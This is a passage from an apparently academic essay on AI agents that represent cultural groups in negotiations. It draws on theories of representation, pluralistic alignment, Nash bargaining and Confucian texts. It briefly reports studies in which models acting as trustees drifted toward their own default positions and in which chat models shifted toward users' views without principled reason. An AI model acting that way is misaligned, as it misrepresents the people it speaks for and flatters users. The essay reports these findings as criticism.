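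Rehfeld argues that the distinction between delegates and trustees combines three separate questions: whether the representative aims at the good of everyone or of one part, whose judgment the representative relies on, and how much the threat of losing the position affects the representative. Burke's ideal member of Parliament aims at the good of the whole, relies on his own judgment and can lose his seat. A cultural agent with a short value description aims at the good of one part, relies on the model's judgment wherever the description gives no guidance, and cannot be voted out. It has a trustee's freedom without the shared purpose or the elections that made that freedom tolerable in Burke's case. The model's judgment is also not neutral. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that models asked to act as trustees for simulated American voters drifted towards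 their own default positions on contested policies.

Even a strict delegate, which looks safer, soon has to go beyond its instructions in a negotiation. Suppose the principal has said only that the law should make children support their parents, and the other side offers a higher state pension if the agent drops the law. The agent needs to know how much its principal values the law compared with the pension. Two people who both strongly favour the law would get the same score on a survey that records only their support for it, but they may disagree about the trade. One wants parents to have enough to live on and would gladly take the pension, while the other wants children to honour their parents, which a pension does nothing to achieve.

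Even instructions on every clause may not be enough. In this invented example, five members of a group vote separately on three parts of a proposed agreement.

| Member | Legal duty on children | Higher tax to fund home care | Larger inheritance for the child who provides care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

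Each clause wins by three votes to two, so a faithful delegate would accept all three. But members 1, 2 and 3 each oppose two of the clauses. If they care equally about each clause, they will vote against the whole agreement, which loses three to two. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described this kind of result in 1976. A delegate can avoid the problem only by asking members about whole agreements, and which ones to ask about isn't clear until the bargaining is well advanced.

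Human negotiators usually get authority in advance or bring the deal back for approval. Salkin discusses a closed meeting during the Montgomery bus boycott, at which Martin Luther King gave the city and the bus company a list of requests on behalf of the boycotters. The city and the company had reason to believe that the boycotters would keep to any agreement he reached. In Salkin's view, King's right to give that impression depended on whether the boycotters had accepted him as their representative. About 40,000 Black residents rode the buses, too many to ask one by one, so the organisers had consulted leaders from different parts of the community when they planned the boycott. King also published the details of the closed meeting, which the boycotters might not have learned otherwise.

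An unauthorised concession can do harm even when it binds nobody. In his Atlanta speech, Washington said that the wisest Black Americans considered agitation over social equality "the extremest folly". W. E. B. Du Bois objected that white Southerners were only too willing to treat Washington's modest requests as everything Black Americans wanted. Salkin calls this an anchoring effect, since the first offer makes it harder for the group to take a different position later. If a "Confucian" agent accepted a cap of 5 per cent of a child's income, a South Korean pensioners' association that asked for more might be told that its own culture had already accepted 5 per cent.

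### Speaking for people who cannot answer

Permission would solve only part of the problem. In *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, Alcoff (1991) recalls asking her partner to speak for her in a hospital delivery room. Even with permission, she argues, the speaker has to interpret what the other person wants, and so presents a particular version of that person. People who are spoken for also rarely have the power to give or withdraw permission.

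Alcoff traces the growing distrust of speaking for others to two ideas: that speakers' social position affects the meaning and truth of what they say in ways they cannot simply rise above, and that privileged people who speak for less privileged ones have often made their oppression worse. Her example is Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author who wrote semi-fictional accounts of Native Canadian women's lives in the first person, as though she were Native herself. At a feminist book fair in Montreal in 1988, a group of Native writers asked her to step aside because her books were disempowering them, and she agreed. Nobody had questioned her intentions. A language model that answers as a Confucian also speaks in the first person as a member of a group it doesn't belong to, but that group has no comparable forum in which to confront it.

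Alcoff doubts that anyone can cleanly separate speaking about people from speaking for them. Her doubt applies to developers who might say that a value description only reports facts about a group. The two are especially hard to separate in a negotiation, because the agent uses the description to decide what to demand. Letting people speak only for groups they belong to would not be enough either. Alcoff, a Panamanian-American of mixed ethnicity, belongs to several groups that conflict with one another, and she points out that someone still has to decide where each group begins and ends.

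She suggests four guidelines, which are quoted in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. Speakers should analyse their impulse to speak, examine how their location and context affect what they say, take responsibility for their words, and consider the likely or actual effects. For a cultural agent, the developer has to take on these duties. The second is awkward because an agent called "Confucian" still comes from a particular laboratory and runs on a model whose default answers may lean towards the West. Listeners can therefore learn very little about the agent's actual location from its label.

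Saward (2006), in *The Representative Claim*, thinks Pitkin was mistaken to take the represented group largely as given. In his account, would-be representatives offer people a picture of who those people are, which they may accept or reject. He objects to both the delegate and the trustee model because each assumes that a group has fixed interests which its representative can know. In his general form of representation, a maker offers an audience a subject that stands for an object, which is related to a referent.

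In an ordinary election, a member of parliament (the maker) presents herself (the subject) as embodying her constituency's interests (the object) to the constituency (the audience). The referent is the actual constituency, which is always more varied than her picture of it. Since the people she describes are also her audience, they can object to the claim, or "read back" in Saward's term, by asking, for example, "who are you to tell me what I want?" Saward gives an example of a failed claim from the British general election of 2005, when the Conservative leader Michael Howard portrayed the public as deeply worried about immigration and the vote did not support his claim.

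For a cultural agent, the maker is the developer, the subject is the agent, the object is the culture as the value description portrays it, and the referent is the people given that cultural label. The audience is other agents and the researchers who run them. Hardly any of the people described will ever hear the claim to represent them, so they cannot respond to it.

Wilker notes in *Normative Perspectives on Audience-Based Evaluation of Representation* that, in Saward's theory, the audience that judges a claim to represent a group can be the group itself, the whole constituency or political decision-makers. If the other negotiators may judge the claim, a "Confucian" agent's claim succeeds once the "English-speaking" agent treats it as Confucian. In later work, Saward gives the people represented the final say. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepts a claim as provisionally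 legitimate if there is evidence that the appropriate constituencies accept it under reasonable conditions of judgment.

Even when the people represented accept an agent's description of their values, their acceptance can be weak evidence that the description is accurate. Thomas Fossen's *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* sets out a similar problem in politics. If politicians shape what voters want, voters' wishes are no longer an independent standard for judging the politicians. Similarly, people who regularly hear from AI systems what Confucians believe might start to describe themselves in the same terms. If they then approved the agent's description, the description would have partly caused their approval.

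### The cost of silence

Developers could respond to these arguments by no longer building cultural agents, but refusing to speak for others can also do harm. Alcoff describes a prestigious theorist who came to her university to lecture on the political problems of postmodernism. He said that, as a white man, he could not speak for the feminist and post-colonial perspectives behind the criticism of postmodernism, and he lectured on architecture instead. The audience, which included many women and people from oppressed nationalities and races, was disappointed. Alcoff asks whether privileged people who keep quiet in this way abandon a responsibility to speak against oppression.

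Unelected spokespeople can do useful work. Rigoberta Menchú, who speaks both K'iche' and Spanish, put the case of Indigenous communities to the Guatemalan government. Salkin also mentions registered sex offenders, whose interests elected politicians avoid defending for fear of losing votes. *Self-Authorized Representatives* suggests that democrats should not dismiss people like the musician Bono, who claims to represent Africans on AIDS, debt and trade although no African elected him. Some people cannot authorise anyone to speak for them, such as a parent with advanced dementia who can't instruct an agent about a maintenance law, or a grandchild too young to understand it.

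If a discussion between AI systems leaves out a culture's agent, the model's default answers still remain, and these lean towards Western, self-expressive values, as the first section described. Even a clumsy argument for filial duty could be better than none.

This is a good reason to let an agent speak, but not to let it bargain. If the harm of silence is that nobody mentions filial duty, the agent can repair it by mentioning filial duty, without having the power to trade that duty away. The argument is also weaker for most people under these labels, because researchers can ask them directly. Salkin holds that unauthorised representation of oppressed groups requires some justification from the group's need for it and its likely benefits. National majorities in China or the United States have governments and newspapers to speak for them. Linguistic minorities may have a stronger case, though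 an agent could also make their position worse if organisers who can call up a cheap agent in seconds stop looking for a member who is willing to speak.

### Terms for an agent without authority

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, Salkin proposes that an audience should treat someone as speaking for a group only if it has good reason to think that the person knows enough, is willing, and has or would have the group's authorisation. The audience should also have answered any general presumption against treating the person this way. In the elderly-parents case, an agent with only a cultural label fails this test on the knowledge condition alone, since the cultural map behind its label doesn't cover the subject. It could still act as an advocate, making arguments on the group's behalf without committing the group to anything. Salkin's duties for human representatives,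 which include consultation, openness and welcoming criticism, suggest how it should do this.

The developer would have to disclose the value description, who wrote it, the data behind it and the underlying model. The agent's name should be no broader than its evidence, so an agent built from Chinese survey answers should introduce itself that way and not as the voice of Confucian civilisation. It should also say whose views are missing from its data, which in this case might include people who left school early to look after a parent.

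The agent would be allowed to raise considerations, object and propose terms, but not to accept a deal or waive a demand. Any agreement between agents would be a draft for people to consider. Revel and Pénigaud recommend a similar limit for AI systems that summarise public opinion. They argue that a collective will does not exist apart from the procedures people use to express it, so a summary can suggest directions but should not be treated as a binding decision. Developers will find this limit frustrating, because the main attraction of automated negotiation is that agents can conclude a deal themselves.

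People under the label would have a right of reply before anyone relied on the result. They would need to see both the description and the draft in a language they read, and some would need to answer privately. For example, a daughter who looks after her mother may not want her brother to know that she objects to the arrangement. Salkin warns that when oppressed people raise no objection, it is hard to tell whether they agree or their oppression has silenced them, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence of agreement. If a clause would burden some people and they objected to it, nobody should use it until a person had answered them.

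Salkin also wants representatives to train their own competitors, so that a group never depends on a single representative. A developer could do something similar by running several agents under the same cultural label, with conflicting descriptions of the culture. But these agents would share one model's blind spots, so outside groups should be able to enter their own agents or send people.

On these terms, the "Confucian" agent could argue that the law should recognise what children owe their parents, report that people given that label disagree about enforcing that duty, and ask what the proposal would do for a daughter who already cares for her parents. It could help draft the capped duty, but could not accept the cap until the parents who would live on the money and the children who would pay it had seen the draft.

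## Pluralistic alignment and the choice of who gets a seat

Even agents that can only argue and propose terms shape the draft that people later see, and the number of agents on each side affects it too. Giving "Confucian" one agent and "English-speaking" another treats the two labels as equal parties, and designers need a reason for that. Research on pluralistic alignment, which aims to make AI systems serve people with different and conflicting values, offers several ways to include many views, but only some of them represent cultures as parties.

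### Three forms of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three forms of pluralism for a language model. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable views on a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies the public considers acceptable at a given time. A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from whichever perspective someone specifies. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does, so if 60 per cent say yes, the model says yes 60 per cent of the time.

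An Overton-pluralistic "Confucian" agent would report the views that people under the label hold on the maintenance law, including opposition to it, without taking a side. Sorensen and colleagues suggest finding such views by surveying a population, grouping similar answers and keeping those with enough support. The threshold for support therefore determines which views are included. In the invented group A from the first section, 20 people in 100 strongly opposed the law. If designers counted them as a separate view, a threshold of 25 per cent would exclude them and one of 15 per cent would not. A low threshold risks false balance, where a fringe view gets as much space as a common one, so the agent should also report how much support each view has.

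Modular Pluralism, an early system of this kind, came close to giving communities seats. According to *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), models trained on particular communities each contribute a view, and another model merges the views into one answer. The 2026 paper's own method trains a single small model to present several views by itself. This removes the seats, but the views are then chosen in the training data, where the choice is harder to see.

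Cultural negotiators use the steerable form of pluralistic alignment. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes cultural alignment as a popular use of it. Steering an agent faithfully to a culture is difficult because a population seldom agrees on one answer to a dilemma, even though a moral theory may imply one. An agent steered to "Confucian" therefore has to choose among the answers that people under the label give. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad attributes risk stereotyping people or flattening their views. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that naming a group may change a model's answers without making them represent the group faithfully.

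The distributional form keeps minority views but gives a negotiator no single position. To use the whole distribution, designers would have to run the negotiation many times, giving the agent each position as often as survey respondents chose it, or include many agents in the negotiation. They would also need survey data on the question and a reason for choosing one population over another.

Ordinary alignment training seems to work against this form. Sorensen and colleagues compared models before and after such training, using a distance that is zero when a model and a population give the same mix of answers. After training, the distance between Google's Gemma and Japanese respondents rose from 0.33 to 0.51, and its distance from American respondents rose from 0.36 to 0.52. The trained model was further from either group than the two groups were from each other (0.26), probably because it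 concentrated its answers on a few options. These models are old, but the survey simulations described in the first section showed the same narrowness in 2026.

### The case for cultural seats

The usual argument for cultural agents is that models' default answers lean Western. This is a good reason to add missing views to a discussion, but a weaker reason to add them by culture. Sorensen and colleagues cite studies in which models' views skewed male, White, American, liberal and wealthy. Only one of those five traits is a nationality, and an agent that spoke for wealthy liberal men in Shanghai would still skew male, liberal and wealthy.

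Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues against building a single morality into every AI system, even if that morality is correct. He starts from what the philosopher John Rawls called the fact of reasonable pluralism, which is that people hold reasonable but contrasting beliefs about how to live. Someone who had found the moral truth could not expect to convince everyone else of it by evidence and argument. Encoding it in a powerful technology would impose it on those who remained unconvinced, which Gabriel thinks could lead to domination.

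Giving every AI system the same values also risks locking those values in. Many societies once accepted slavery, and reformers would have had a harder task if every adviser and official had relied on a system with that morality built in. Several agents with different values would at least keep people aware of alternatives, but cultural agents can lock values in too. An agent built from old survey answers would keep defending them long after some respondents had changed their minds.

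Gabriel therefore looks for a fair way to choose principles without moral agreement. One possibility is Rawls's overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies accept the same principles for a limited subject, each for their own reasons. Gabriel's main candidate for AI is human rights, which writers have justified from African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. In the elderly-parents case, both agents might accept that no old person should go hungry, one because of filial duty and the other because of an individual right to subsistence.

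They would still disagree about whether children or taxpayers should pay. Gabriel sees the same limit in human rights generally. Rights against violence and interference have wide support but settle few questions, while rights to goods and services give more guidance but have less support.

An overlapping consensus also differs from a bargain. A party to a bargain gives up something it wants and has a reason to reopen the deal when its position improves. Rawls called this a modus vivendi. For an overlapping consensus, Gabriel requires that people still endorse the principles after seeing them in practice. The capped duty from the first section looks more like a bargain, since the "Confucian" agent would prefer no cap and the "English-speaking" agent would prefer no duty.

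Gabriel thinks talk of a consensus on AI may be premature. He cites a review of 84 AI ethics documents by Jobin and colleagues, who found that the documents converged on five principles, including transparency and fairness, but differed widely in how they defined them. Companies had produced the largest share of the documents, and Africa, South and Central America, and Central Asia were underrepresented. Giving these regions seats would be a sensible response, provided that people from the regions filled them.

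He also doubts that each society should simply get AI that follows its own principles. Some practices are oppressive even when they are popular, groups with different moralities come into conflict, and a global technology is hard to divide by territory. The last two points favour negotiation between cultures, but the first means some proposals should be ruled out before negotiation begins.

Gabriel also considers Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or their place in society. This approach has no cultural parties, because people would not know which culture to argue for. Someone who might turn out to be the destitute mother, the son with a full-time job or the daughter who gives up work would look closely at how the law treats each of them.

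### What a list of values loses

How useful a seat is depends on the instructions that come with it. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that the two usual ways of recording values both lose the reasons behind them. A ranking of preferences may show that someone puts career before relationships, but not whether the reason is ambition or social pressure. A written principle can hold more, but a model has to guess how to apply it. For example, if a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, a model instructed to be helpful could take that to mean giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the concepts. Edelman and colleagues add that people who are asked for their values sometimes offer slogans, such as "Family Values".

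"Filial duty" in a value description has the same defects. Someone who uses it to mean that children should repay what their parents spent on them has a reason to want a law requiring children to support their parents, but someone whose sense of duty comes from worrying about what the neighbours will say has a reason to keep the matter out of court.

In *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025) criticize treating culture as a collection of facts. They borrow the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's example of a twitch and a wink, which are the same movement of the eyelid, though only the wink is a message. The money a son sends his mother each month could likewise express affection, settle a debt or excuse him from visiting. Orlowski and colleagues conclude that AI can never fully represent a culture, and that developers should choose a specific context instead.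 Here, that might be how siblings in Korean cities share the cost of a parent's care. An agent with that brief would be better informed about its subject, but there are many such contexts, and each could be given a seat.

Better descriptions would not help if the process then hid the disagreement. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) object that all three of Sorensen's forms assess a model's answers as a whole. A model could match a whole population's views by agreeing with each user, and no user would meet a different view. Vishwarupe and colleagues want models to state the limits of the view they present, point out conflicts, and change position only for a reason. In a small test on contested questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, both since superseded, tended to move towards the user's view without a principled reason.

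Their last requirement fits awkwardly with bargaining. If the "Confucian" agent drops the law in return for a higher state pension, it has accepted a trade without being shown that the law was wrong. The draft should therefore record the clause as a concession and list what the parties still dispute. Otherwise, readers may mistake the agreement for a shared conviction.

Disagreement within groups is large. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate model answers to prompts about gender. People who rated the same answer differed in about 85 per cent of cases. On average, men rated answers 18 per cent less toxic than women did. But agreement on toxicity within each gender, ethnic and political group they compared was only 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 1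 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

Ali and colleagues then trained models on the ratings. Keeping the raters' disagreements reduced toxicity about 53 per cent more than training on the majority's rating. Toxicity is a very different subject from parental maintenance, but the result is a reason to keep dissenting answers in an agent's instructions instead of settling the disagreement by a vote beforehand.

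### Seats for the people affected

Contractualism offers another way to choose the parties. It judges a decision by whether the people affected would agree to it under fair conditions. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems approximate such agreements with as much effort as the case deserves. A system might apply an existing rule, simulate a negotiation, or have actual people negotiate when the case is new and needs a definite agreement. For the maintenance law, the parties would be parents, children who pay, children who provide care, and taxpayers. The daughter in the earlier example would have a seat, whatever her culture, because the care clause costs her £300 a week.

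Levine and colleagues tested part of the idea on four models with 240 invented cases, such as whether an agent should open a collaborator's protected file when it can't reach the collaborator. In half the cases the usual rule gave the right answer, and in the other half breaking it would benefit everyone. Models that followed rules did badly on the second half. Models that simulated a bargain got nearly everything right but produced the most text, and models that first chose a method according to the stakes fell in between.

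However, the researchers had set the right answers themselves, using the same standard of mutual benefit that they described in the bargaining prompt. The test shows that models can reason this way when asked, but not that real collaborators would consent.

Edelman and colleagues would also have each party bring "thick models of value" to the negotiation, which record a value together with its reasons and its connections to other values. In one existing method, Moral Graph Elicitation, a language model interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to in deciding. Some people who began with an answer like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" turned out to care about whether she could consult mentors with more life experience. Participants then judge whether someone would become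 wiser by moving from one value to another, and these judgments determine which values rank highest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent thought the process and the output were fair, even if their own value did not win.

With descriptions like these, two cultural agents might find that both sides want the mother to keep her dignity, and look for a form of support that doesn't require her to sue her children. But the method requires people to accept that one value can be wiser than another, and a sample from one country can't show that people elsewhere would. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical.

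### How merging two parties costs them

However good the descriptions are, a negotiation rule has to count something as one party. The Nash bargaining solution, which Levine and colleagues use to define their ideal, shows how much depends on this. Each party compares what it would get from an agreement with what it would get if the talks failed, and the difference is its gain. The solution is the agreement that maximises the product of all the gains:

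(*u*<sub>1</sub> − *d*<sub>1</sub>) × (*u*<sub>2</sub> − *d*<sub>2</sub>) × … × (*u*<sub>n</sub> − *d*<sub>n</sub>)

Here *u*<sub>1</sub> is what the first party gets from the agreement and *d*<sub>1</sub> is what it gets without one.

The mathematician John Nash derived the rule from a few conditions. No alternative to the chosen outcome should make one party better off without making another worse off. Parties in identical positions should gain equally. Removing options that the parties would not have chosen should not change the outcome. The units a party uses to measure its gains should not matter, so an agent can't improve its position by doubling all its scores. *On the Pricing of Recommendations and Recommending Strategically* (2009) notes that the rule and the Nash equilibrium have only John Nash in common. An equilibrium, which some simulated cultural negotiations use, is a set of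 strategies in which no party can gain by changing its own strategy alone, and it may leave everyone worse off than they need to be.

Suppose that a Chinese, a Japanese and an American agent divide a £12 million fund for the care of elderly people. Each values every pound equally, and none gets anything without an agreement. The product of their shares is largest when each takes £4 million, a third of the fund. For example, 4 × 4 × 4 is 64, while 5 × 4 × 3 is 60. If the Chinese and Japanese agents instead share a single seat labelled "Confucian", there are two parties and each gets £6 million. If the Confucian seat's members split this equally, they get £3 million each, or a quarter of the fund. The American share rises from a third to a half, although nobody's needs or values have changed.

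The economist John Harsanyi pointed out this effect in 1977, and it is now called the Harsanyi paradox or joint-bargaining paradox. Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, treat a merged group as an "institutional player" whose preferences combine those of its members, which also describes a cultural agent quite well. Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, reports Chae and Heidhues's explanation that members who could each have made proposals now share a single right to talk, which helps the outsiders.

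The paradox holds when nothing happens without everyone's consent. Workers can gain from a union because they can strike together, and Chae and Heidhues show that merging may help when smaller groups can achieve something without the rest. Vidal-Puga discusses an example by Krasa, Temimi and Yannelis in which two players can earn 2.5 as a pair without the third. Bargaining as one unit raises their expected shares from 1.22 to 1.25 each. If poor information cuts what the pair can earn to 2, bargaining as one unit lowers their shares from about 1.14 to 1.13. A cultural agent is usually in a worse position than the pair in either case because it can't organise a strike or a boycott. Its members therefore lose a turn by sharing a label without gaining anything to threaten with.

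### One seat per cluster

A designer who gave one agent to each of the cultural map's eight clusters would merge very large groups of people into single parties. The Confucian cluster has about 1.6 billion people, roughly seven-eighths of them in mainland China. The United States, Great Britain, Australia and New Zealand together have about 440 million. If each cluster had an equal seat, each person in those four countries would count for more than three and a half times as much as each person in the Confucian cluster.

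Europe has about 740 million people, fewer than half as many as the Confucian cluster, but the map divides most of it into Protestant, Catholic and Orthodox clusters. In an equal division among eight parties, these three would get 37.5 per cent between them and the Confucian cluster 12.5 per cent. If the map-makers, who were not trying to allocate bargaining power, had drawn one line around all three, there would be six parties with 16.7 per cent each.

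The same arithmetic that divides a sum of money can also shift a compromise on policy. In this invented case, the parties negotiate a cap, from 0 to 10 per cent, on the share of income that the law could make a child pay. The parties in Confucian seats all want 10, and those in English-speaking seats all want 0. Each side's gain is the distance between the cap and the other side's preferred figure, and failed talks would be as bad for each side as giving in completely. With *a* Confucian seats and *b* English-speaking ones, the Nash solution maximises *c*<sup>*a*</sup>(10 − *c*)<sup>*b*</sup>, where *c* is the cap, which gives *c* = 10*a*/(*a* + *b*).

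| Arrangement | Confucian weight | English-speaking weight | Agreed cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One seat per label | 1 | 1 | 5% |
| China and Japan against the United States | 2 | 1 | 6.7% |
| One seat for each of the six Confucian members and the four countries above | 6 | 4 | 6% |
| One Confucian seat against the four countries | 1 | 4 | 2% |
| Weighted by population, in billions | 1.6 | 0.44 | 7.8% |

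For a child who earns £30,000, the cap could be anything from £600 to £2,340 a year, and each side's preferences are the same in every row.

### Repairing the count

Population weights remove the paradox. The designers raise each party's gain to the power of its weight before multiplying the gains together. In the £12 million example, a Confucian seat with a weight of two would get two-thirds of the fund, so its Chinese and Japanese members would again have £4 million each. Merging or splitting would not change their shares. Vidal-Puga reaches the same result with a procedure in which a coalition's chance of having its proposal put to the others is proportional to its size.

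Weighting by size rewards recruitment, though. In an example from Vidal-Puga, two players can share 1 only if they agree, so each would expect half. A third player who contributes nothing then joins the second. Under his formula, the first player's share falls to a third, the second's rises to seven-twelfths and the newcomer gets a twelfth. An agent whose weight depended on headcount would have a similar reason to claim to represent the Christian nurse in Seoul, Korean emigrants in Los Angeles and anyone else with a doubtful connection to the label. Letting people decide whether they belong, as Benhabib requires, would limit this, but it would not help a Japanese dissenter inside a Confucian seat, where mainland China would supply most of the weight.

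Separate seats for countries or sub-traditions would give that dissenter a better chance. But if every seat counts equally, each side gains by splitting into more seats. In the table, one Confucian seat against four English-speaking ones gets a cap of 2 per cent, while six Confucian seats get a cap of 6 per cent. The English-speaking side could respond by adding seats for Scotland and Wales, or for all fifty American states.

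Designers can stop this race by giving each label a fixed total weight for its seats to share. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) outlines a precedent from bargaining theory. In 1972, Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten extended Nash's rule to players with private information, who might be any of several "types". One of their axioms concerned splitting a type. Their solution weights each type by its probability, so dividing one type into two less likely ones doesn't change the result. Fixed totals for cultural labels would work the same way, but designers would still have to decide how large each total should be.

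People could also form parties after stating their views. In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026), each agent records how well each option serves each value, how much weight it gives each value, and how far it would compromise on both. The method links agents whose positions are close enough, and each group reaches its own agreement. A daughter in Seoul and a daughter in Sydney might be in the same group. On data from a European values survey and a participatory policy exercise, the method gave individuals substantially better results, by their own measures, than existing ways of combining value systems.

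This suits cases in which several agreements can coexist, such as a personal assistant advising different families. A country can have only one maintenance law, so the groups would still have to bargain with one another, and designers would have to decide how much weight each group gets. Members might also understate how far they would compromise, hoping to pull their group's position towards their own.

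Giving each person a seat avoids labels altogether. In the invented survey from the first section, 100 people across the two groups favoured the law and 80 opposed it, leaving out the undecided. If each of the 180 had a seat and wanted either the full 10 per cent or nothing, the agreed cap would be 5.6 per cent. This is close to what two labelled agents would reach, but it counts the 40 supporters in group B, whom a group B agent arguing for zero would have misrepresented. People can't gain by splitting themselves in two, but they could easily run two agents, so organisers would have to check identities.

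With so many parties, the Nash solution has a serious practical flaw. It never makes anyone worse off than they would be without an agreement, so one committed opponent who preferred failed talks to any law could block every law. Sorensen and colleagues describe a "jury" approach that can avoid this. Designers model each juror's scores separately and combine them with a welfare function, whose setting α determines how much inequality matters. At α = 0 the function takes the average. At α = 1 it takes the geometric mean, which ranks options as the Nash product does if the scores measure gains. As α grows towards infinity, only the lowest score counts.

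In another invented example, the three members of the family from the earlier section score two possible clauses out of 10.

| Clause | Mother | Son | Daughter | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children may provide care instead of paying | 8 | 9 | 1 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 1 |
| Both children pay according to income | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 4 |

The second clause does better on every measure except the average. A cultural agent that worked from its members' average would therefore have bargained for the first clause, which does least for the daughter. With a jury, designers have to choose a measure openly, but they need a lot of data on each juror, and most versions of the method assume that the mother's 8 and the son's 9 are on the same scale.

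Someone also has to choose the jurors. Sorensen and colleagues allow for representative juries and for juries that amplify particular people, such as members of an online community who face extra harassment. A small random sample might include no daughters who gave up work to care for a parent, which is a good reason to reserve places for them. Reserved places would give people a reason to claim to be carers, but organisers can check whether a woman looks after her mother much more easily than whether she is Confucian.

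## What texts show about disagreement within Confucian and English-speaking thought

It is hard to check whether someone is Confucian, partly because Confucians have disagreed for more than two thousand years about what being Confucian requires. A short list of Confucian values leaves out this disagreement.

### Confucianism in four values

Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PICACO*, tested a way to write prompts that make a language model express several values at once, so they needed sets of values that belong together. For Confucianism they chose four of Schwartz's ten values: benevolence, conformity, tradition and security. They explain that they started from the Five Constants, which Confucian scholars have treated as the central virtues since the Han dynasty (206 BCE to 220 CE), and matched them with Schwartz's values.

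| Virtue | Usual meaning | Matching value |
|---|---|---|
| *Ren* | Humaneness | Benevolence |
| *Yi* | Rightness | Conformity |
| *Li* | Ritual and proper conduct | Tradition |
| *Zhi* and *xin* | Wisdom and trustworthiness | Security |

The match for *yi* is the weakest. Jiang and colleagues first describe *yi* as moral insight that goes beyond following rules, then liken it to conformity because they think it requires people to adjust their thoughts and actions to social expectations. But people most need a sense of what is right when everyone around them expects something wrong.

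The *Analects*, a collection of sayings by Confucius (551–479 BCE) and his followers, contains many examples. In one conversation, translated by Eno (2015) in *The Analects of Confucius*, a disciple asks about a man whom his whole village loves. Confucius replies that it would be better if the good villagers loved him and the bad ones hated him. Elsewhere he says that anyone who sees what is right and fails to do it lacks courage. His advice on serving a ruler is "Do not deceive him, but be willing to offend him." He also warns a duke that a bad ruler whom nobody contradicts may destroy the state.

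In the fourth century BCE, a king asked Mencius whether a subject may kill his ruler, referring to a notorious tyrant of an earlier dynasty. Mencius answered that he had heard of the execution of an outcast but not of the killing of a ruler, because a man who violates humaneness and rightness no longer counts as a ruler. He also told the king that if a ruler treats his ministers like straw, they will regard him as an enemy.

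The Chinese Text Project's *Way of the Son*, a chapter of the book named after the third-century BCE philosopher Xunzi, ranks filial behaviour at home as a minor virtue and following what is right rather than one's father as a great one. A filial son disobeys when obedience would endanger his parents, disgrace them, or require him to behave like a beast. For example, a daughter is being filial if she calls a doctor for her sick father after he forbids it. In the same chapter, Confucius says that obedience alone does not make a son filial, because the son must also examine why he is obeying.

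An agent that has "conformity" in place of *yi* loses the standard by which a Confucian child or official can object. The other three values also leave out parts of Confucian thought. Schwartz defines benevolence as concern for people with whom one is in frequent contact, but Confucius wants a young man to care broadly for people at large. "Tradition" doesn't capture how selective Confucius was about customs. He accepted silk ceremonial caps instead of the traditional linen because they were cheaper and everyone wore them. But when everyone began to bow at the top of the steps to the hall, he kept bowing at the bottom because he found the new habit arrogant. "Security", which Schwartz defines partly as the stability of society, is hard to reconcile with Mencius's view of tyrants.

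The list has some support in the classics. In the *Analects*, the disciple You Ruo says that people who are filial to their parents rarely like to oppose their superiors. Confucius advises a son whose parents reject his advice to remain respectful and not disobey them. He once sums up filial duty as "Never disobey", though he then explains this as serving one's parents, burying them and sacrificing to them according to ritual.

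The classics also conflict with one another. Mencius thought a father should not teach his own son, because correction leads to anger and estrangement between them is the greatest misfortune. In the *Xunzi* chapter, a father needs a son who will object to his conduct, just as a state needs ministers who will. Eno points out that many people wrote the *Analects* over several centuries, and that some of its passages look like a conversation between Confucians with different views.

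Views about which texts matter have also changed over time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Xunzi*, scholars for most of imperial history cited Xunzi as a Confucian who had gone astray, and he has become widely recognised as a great thinker only in recent decades. Modern writers often quote Mencius's answer about the tyrant, but no surviving source from the Han dynasty does. In 1394 the first Ming emperor had officials produce an edition of the *Mencius* that left out 85 passages, including the comparison with straw. A description of Confucian thought based on the best-known passages would therefore reflect which passages modern readers favour.

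The four values are also a poor test of whether a model sounds Confucian. Jiang and colleagues had a second model rate answers from 1 to 5 for how well they expressed each set of values. Without instructions about values, the now outdated GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 3.4 for Confucianism and 2.7 for "modern liberalism", which they defined as universalism, self-direction, hedonism and stimulation. They acknowledge that including hedonism may oversimplify liberalism. The comparison is rough because each set had separate test prompts. Taken at face value, the scores would make the model more Confucian than liberal, although most research finds that models lean Western. A likelier explanation is that helpful assistants often sound kind and careful but seldom encourage people to seek pleasure or excitement.

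### Four modern Confucians

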